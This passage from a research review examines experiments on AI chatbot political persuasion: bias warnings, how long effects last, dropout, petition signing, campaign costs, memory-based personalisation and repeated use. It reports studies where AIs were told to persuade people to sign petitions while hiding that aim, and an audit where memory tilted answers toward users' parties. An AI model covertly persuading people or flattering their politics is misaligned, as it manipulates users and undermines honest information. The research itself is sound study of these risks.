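In the chatbot experiments by Kim and colleagues, however, a Democratic or Republican label changed people's feelings about the parties but did not detectably change their positions on the issue. No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people a default model's values reduces its influence on their political attitudes. The warnings that worked were all about chatbots instructed to persuade.

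### Why more trust need not mean more attitude change

An AI that shares a person's politics mostly supports what they already believe, so it has little room to move them. Suppose that a liberal rates a policy at 8 out of 10. A liberal AI that argues for 10 moves them 30% of the remaining distance, because they trust it. A conservative AI that argues for 0 moves them only 10% of the distance. The shifts are

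liberal AI: 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6

conservative AI: 0.1 × (0 − 8) = −0.8

The AI that the person distrusts changes their answer more, even though they resist it three times as strongly.

Trust in AI is also broader than finding a particular argument convincing. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced attitude change but did not significantly affect general trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. By contrast, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which studied a chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals, found that participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after a disclosure halfway through the session, but their attitudes moved much as before. Because the disclosure always came at the same point, tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings.

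Trust probably matters more for which AI people choose. In the ideological-fit studies, a chatbot's recommendations also influenced real donations among people who did not know the charity, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. If liberals and conservatives each pick an AI that shares their views, they may take its advice on unfamiliar questions and hear few arguments against their existing opinions.

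### The maker's country

In a July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues found no sign that an AI's arguments were more or less persuasive when people were told it came from a foreign company. They introduced the same model, GPT-4o, to 403 Americans either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. The model then argued against each person's view on whether national security requires some government surveillance, or on whether social media makes people stupid.

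Before the conversation, people trusted the Chinese model's goodwill and integrity less, by 0.26 standard deviations, but rated its competence the same. Their attitudes then changed by similar amounts whichever model they talked to, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations. Inattention can't explain this, because the analysis included only people who remembered the model's name and country. Participants also showed little open hostility, with only ten of their 1,209 messages disparaging the AI or its origin.

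The evidence for "no difference" over "a difference" is weaker for the surveillance topic alone, at about 3.5 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for both topics together. Neither topic involved an obvious Chinese interest, so people had little reason to connect the model's arguments with its country. People might be more resistant to an AI from a Chinese company that defended China's claim to Taiwan.

Details about the maker's politics also added little in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. The warning with details about Altman reduced persuasion only slightly more than the party warning without them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

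### Do warnings also block accurate information?

A warning that makes people doubt everything an AI writes could protect them from false claims but also lead them to reject true ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison found evidence of this with a chatbot instructed to be truthful and to explain the consensus among economists. Among people who strongly agreed with a mistaken view, 34% of those shown a blank screen instead of a warning abandoned it, compared with 22% of those shown the strongest warning. That warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

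Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read a warning that the same model leaned right. Each warning used true but selective facts about Altman to support its claim. The researchers found no clear difference between the parties in how much the warnings reduced persuasion. A politician could therefore use a few accurate details to turn supporters against a truthful chatbot, whether or not it was biased on the question they had asked.

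It is less clear that some of the lost persuasion would have made people's views more accurate. One of the "mistaken" views was that the government should balance its budget as a household does, which is partly a judgement about what governments ought to do. The prompt also left GPT-4.1 to work out what economists agree on. But the objection is harder to dismiss for rent control and tax cuts, because those statements are about effects that economists can study.

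Orchinik and Rand chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, so less persuasion did not necessarily mean less accurate beliefs. They acknowledge not testing whether their warning also weakens socially beneficial persuasion. General trust did not fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that people kept listening to accurate claims.

A useful warning would help people tell true claims from false ones. In the most persuasive British conversations, the AI made roughly 16 true claims and seven false ones. If a warning made people reject 28% of each kind, they would reject about two false claims and four or five true ones. Warned participants argued more, which might help them find the weak claims. But none of the warning studies reports whether they rejected false claims more often than true ones. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a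 truthful or a misleading chatbot, with or without a warning.

Until then, the case for disclosure is strongest when someone has told an AI to persuade. People then know about instructions they would otherwise have to guess, and they can decide how much weight to give the arguments. Disclosure would hurt a public health agency's campaign too, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties once they knew its instructions. Disclosure also depends on the campaign reporting its instructions truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be legally binding and open to audit.

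## Do the changes last, and do they matter outside the survey?

In most of these experiments, people give their final answer within minutes of using the AI. Any effect on politics depends on how much of the change lasts until they vote, sign a petition or argue with a neighbour, so several teams have questioned participants again days or weeks later.

### What remained at follow-up

| Study and subject | Delay | Share of the first effect that remained | Dropout before the follow-up |
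|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: British policies | One month | 36% to 42% | Not stated in the main text |
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*: benefits for illegal immigrants | Five weeks | 57% | 34% |
| Lin and colleagues: Harris or Trump | Over a month | 34% | 16% |
| Walter: aid to Ukraine | 29 days on average | Still significant; no percentage given | 30% |
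| Crabtree and colleagues: transgender rights | One week | 19% to 99%, depending on the question; none clearly different from zero | 56% (control), 58% (AI) |
| Teng and colleagues: moral judgements | 14 to 16 days | All of it | 11% |
| Rahman and colleagues: value priorities | The next task | Almost none | Not applicable |

If the average 9.4-point shift in the British trials faded at the rate in the table, 3.4 to 3.9 points would remain after a month.

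The teams calculated these percentages in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. The 57% comes from comparing groups at both times. Chatbots raised average support across three questions about benefits for illegal immigrants by 9.1 points out of 100 at first and by 5.2 points five weeks later (0.363 and 0.206 points on the original five-point scale). On one of those questions, the share of people who supported in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points at first but was only about 5 points higher at the follow-up, so 38% of the effect remained by that measure.

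Lin and colleagues instead predicted each person's change at the follow-up from their change during the first session:

follow-up change = a + b × immediate change + c × first answer + error

Lin and colleagues found that b, the average share of a change that lasted, was 0.34, so someone who moved 10 points during the session was still, on average, about 3.4 points from where they started. They chose this method because comparing groups often misses an effect that has partly faded. In their simulations, a group comparison detected a lasting effect 41% of the time and this method 85% of the time. However, b also includes changes that people would have made just by thinking about the candidates. Lin and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to have distorted the result in a session of about eight minutes.

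The group comparison gave a similar share, 26%, but that result could be due to chance. Results for voting intentions were mixed. At the follow-up, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one, but the equivalent gap for Trump had disappeared.

### Why some changes faded faster

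Forgetting is a likely cause. In the simple model where an answer is the average of a person's considerations, the person with 20 considerations about abortion moved 1.2 points after reading five new ones. If they forgot three of the five within a month, their answer would be (160 + 4) ÷ 22 ≈ 7.5, about 0.5 points from where they began. The person who had a single consideration about covenant marriage would keep much more of the change. If they also remembered two of the five new considerations, their answer would be (8 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4, and four points of the original five-point change would remain.

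This could be why changes in views of Trump and Harris faded somewhat more than changes in views on benefits for illegal immigrants, a topic most people probably think about less. Voters also kept hearing about both candidates after the experiment, and each new consideration reduces the influence of those the AI raised. But the gap between 34% and 57% may also come from differences in how the two figures were calculated.

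Other effects probably depended on what people had in mind at the time. Rahman and colleagues' participants gave more weight to personal ambition after discussing one dilemma with an AI, but a new dilemma then turned their attention elsewhere. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot with a party label changed people's feelings towards the parties, but most of that change disappeared within a month.

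Changes in moral judgements lasted best. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction over the two weeks after the conversation, from 4.4 to 4.7 when it had argued for strictness and from 7.1 to 7.0 when it had argued for leniency. The later ratings did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. The researchers' statement that the effects grew stronger refers to standardised effect sizes.

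Memory may have contributed to this pattern. Minutes after a first rating, people can remember it and stay close to it, which hides some of the usual drift towards the middle of the scale. Two weeks later they have probably forgotten it, so more of the drift appears. Because the chatbot had nearly always argued towards the middle, this drift could be mistaken for persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out regression to the mean, but the analysis that covered both directions included only 26 people, so a modest drift would have been hard to detect.

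The same researchers suggest that AI influence may outlast human influence, because earlier work found that conformity with other people fades within about three days. The immigration experiment is a fairer test, because the researchers followed both people who had interacted with a chatbot and people who had watched a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy. After five weeks, 57% of the chatbot's effect and 56% of the video's effect remained.

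### How dropout can distort the answer

A follow-up survey covers only the people who come back. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view, and the remaining share fell from 34% to 25%. The same assumption would lower the 57% in the immigration experiment to about 37% (0.57 × 0.66).

Dropout distorts the result further if different kinds of people leave each group. Crabtree and colleagues had already lost more people from the AI group than from the control group in the first session. By the follow-up a week later, about 63% of those assigned to the AI were missing, compared with 57% of the control group. Without any adjustment, the effect on agreement with transgender rights appears to have grown during that week, from 0.127 to 0.186 standard deviations. The researchers then adjusted for people's earlier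 feelings and gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had left:

| Outcome | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with transgender rights (standard deviations) | 0.088 | 0.087 |
| Willingness to act (standard deviations) | 0.231 | 0.043 |
| Warmth towards transgender people (points out of 100) | 3.9 | 1.7 |

With these adjustments, the apparent growth disappears. None of the one-week effects is statistically significant, but the reasons differ. The effect on willingness to act shrank, perhaps because the chatbot had ended by suggesting action and people no longer felt bound by what they had told it. The estimate for agreement with rights stayed the same size but lost significance because fewer than half of the participants remained, so it is unclear whether this effect faded or lasted.

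Walter checked whether the people who returned for the follow-up had been unusually easy to persuade. They had not, since the chatbot had moved them nearly as far in the first session as it moved the full sample. This check can't show whether the change lasted equally well among people who didn't return. Walter also disguised the follow-up as an unrelated survey, with a different researcher name, a new design and extra questions. People who didn't connect the two surveys had little reason to repeat an earlier answer out of consistency or to please the researcher.

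### Petitions and donations

Moving a survey slider takes little effort, so people might do it without being willing to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured action directly in two UK experiments, with 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. They gave each participant one of eight real petitions. One asked the government to let people seeking asylum work, while others opposed facial recognition or called for parliamentary seats to be allocated in proportion to votes. Most participants talked with an AI instructed in its system prompt to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

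To count as having signed, a participant had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click the final button. The persuasive AI raised the share who did this by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The AI had smaller effects on how much money people gave or raised. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the AI led them to give about 8p more of it to the organisation behind the petition. They could also raise 3p for the organisation with each click in a dull task of up to 100 clicks. Those who had talked with the persuasive AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, but this result was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, the AI raised the share of participants who directed a 25p donation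 to the organisation by 6.1 percentage points.

The researchers compared their results with earlier petition experiments and found effects similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments varied widely. Participants in this study also saw the petition immediately after a conversation about it, and they were paid to take part. Signing a petition takes little effort, so the results don't show that an AI could get people to attend a protest or volunteer for a campaign.

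Walter found no effect on action, but the test was much weaker. Participants could open a news article about Ukraine or copy a ready-made message to their representative in Congress, but so few did either that even a large difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed. The chatbot had also argued for a position without asking anyone to act on it.

### Does a change in attitude predict action?

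Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the AIs that most increased support for a petition also did the most to increase signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations compare versions of the AI, such as Grok 4 with a particular prompt. They don't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign than people who didn't. They are also very imprecise because there are so few versions to compare. The standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

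Comparing the prompts gives firmer evidence, and suggests that facts matter more for changing people's views than for getting them to sign. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did not raise signing any more than they did. In the second, it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Giving facts still had about two thirds of the effect of the combined prompt, so much of the increase in signing may come from directly asking people to sign.

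Attitudes also moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among those who had. The researchers did not plan this analysis for the first experiment, but it makes sense that supporters need prompting more than persuasion. The US election trial shows a similar pattern in stated intentions. The chatbot that backed a voter's own candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about two points out of 100 compared with the opposing chatbot. None of these experiments recorded whether anyone voted.

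Measuring behavior as well as agreement matters for human rights, because agreement is often already near the top of the scale. For example, someone who already fully supported the right to seek asylum might, after talking to an AI, sign a petition to let asylum seekers work. A study that measured only agreement would miss that effect.

### Reaching people and paying for it

Researchers pay participants to talk with a chatbot. A campaign has to find people who are willing to do so, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* includes this step in the calculation. It starts from the idea that people must receive a message before they can accept it:

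people persuaded = people reached × average effect

cost per person persuaded = cost per person reached ÷ average effect

The researchers first applied this to video advertisements that YouTube viewers can't skip. Campaign staff told them that such ads had cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. A month after the experiment, the teacher's video still had an effect of about five percentage points. Because viewers at home pay less attention than survey participants, the researchers assumed that only 1% of this effect, or 0.05 percentage points, would remain in real life. The cost per person persuaded is then

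$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

For the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. With the full effect of five percentage points, the cost per person persuaded is

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74

Offering people $1 to chat brought this down to $53, and recruiting them through the survey company Prolific brought it down to $48.

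The chatbot comes out cheaper only because the researchers cut their estimate of the video's effect by 99% and did not reduce the chatbot's. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would carry over to real life and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of the ads to about $7 per person persuaded. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

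A conversation recruited through the unpaid ads cost about 74 times as much as a video view, so it would need to be about 74 times as persuasive outside the survey to be as cost-effective. That is possible, since people who choose to chat are paying attention and many people ignore ads. But if the video kept more than about 1.4% of its survey effect, it would be more cost-effective. In Chen, Kalla and Le's later experiment, newer chatbots were about a third more persuasive than a short campaign video, which is far too small an advantage to change this comparison.

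Finding enough people is even harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad that offered $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot persuaded 5% of those 73, the average effect on everyone who saw the ad would be 0.04 percentage points, no better than the heavily discounted video. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would persuade about 5,500 people at the same 5% rate.

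A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for people's attention, because its users arrive with their own questions. Roughly 20 million Americans used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. A small political lean in a default model could therefore reach far more people than a persuasive chatbot that has to advertise for users.

### When people's chatbots give different answers

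People who use the same product may receive different answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University found this in an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the November 2026 midterms. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the project subtracted this variation before judging the effect of memory.

Switching memory on changed the partisan slant of answers by an extra 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on a scale from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). The change was largest for questions about news. The average tilt towards the user's own party was 0.10 standard deviations, only about 1.4% of the width of the scale. The project found no substantial differences in tone or cited sources, so users would have had little chance of noticing.

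A move towards the user's party can make an answer more balanced. When a Republican who cared most about drug prices asked how to vote in Ohio's Senate race, the answer scored −1.5 (on the Democratic side) without memory and 0 (neutral) with it. The Michigan Democrat's answer went from neutral without memory to strongly Democratic with it.

The audit is preliminary and measured answers rather than opinions, so it can't show that memory changed anyone's views. If memory does change views, its effect on a population would differ from that of a model that leans the same way for everyone. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and their average support for a policy is 70 and 30 out of 100. If a model moves everyone up by two points, to 72 and 32, overall support rises from 50 to 52 and the gap between the parties stays at 40. If personalised answers instead move each party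 two points away from the other, to 72 and 28, overall support stays at 50 but the gap grows to 44.

Chatbots that all lean the same way could tip a close vote, while chatbots that lean toward each user's own views would mainly push the parties apart. The parties could also move apart if people chose different chatbots according to their politics, which is plausible because people place more trust in chatbots that share their views. Most experiments would miss any effect of a chatbot remembering its user, because participants talk with a model that has no record of their earlier conversations. That effect might still be small, since experiments have not consistently found that people's views harden when a chatbot agrees with them.

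### Repeated use

The political experiments described here each measure the effect of a single sitting. None randomly assigned people to use an AI for weeks or months and tracked their political views, so the effect of regular use remains unknown. The cost framework paper predicts that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel a bond with them, but it studied only one conversation per person.

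Simple arithmetic shows why the answer could matter. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by s points and that a share k of any change is left when the next one begins. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

total shift = s ÷ (1 − k)

If each conversation shifts views by 2 points out of 100, as in some experiments with default models, and 40% of that shift remains after a month, monthly conversations would eventually produce a total shift of 2 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 3.3 points. If the shift fades at a steady rate, about 80% would remain after a week, and weekly conversations would eventually produce a total shift of 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10 points.

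Ten points is probably much too high, because the estimate assumes that someone discusses the same issue every week and that the AI always has something new to add. Only about 4% of logged conversations are political. The formula also assumes that the effect fades steadily. If most of the fading happens in the first few days and the remaining 40% lasts, each weekly conversation would leave 0.8 points behind. The total would then grow more slowly at first than under steady fading, but would pass 10 points within three months. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single follow-up, so they would need to question the same people several times after one conversation.

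A direct test would randomly assign people to different default models for several months and measure their views in disguised monthly surveys. Dropout would be a serious problem, because more than half of Crabtree and colleagues' participants were gone after a week. Some people would also use another chatbot instead of their assigned one. Researchers would have to count these people in their original groups to preserve the random assignment, so the measured difference would probably be smaller than the effect on people who used only their assigned model.
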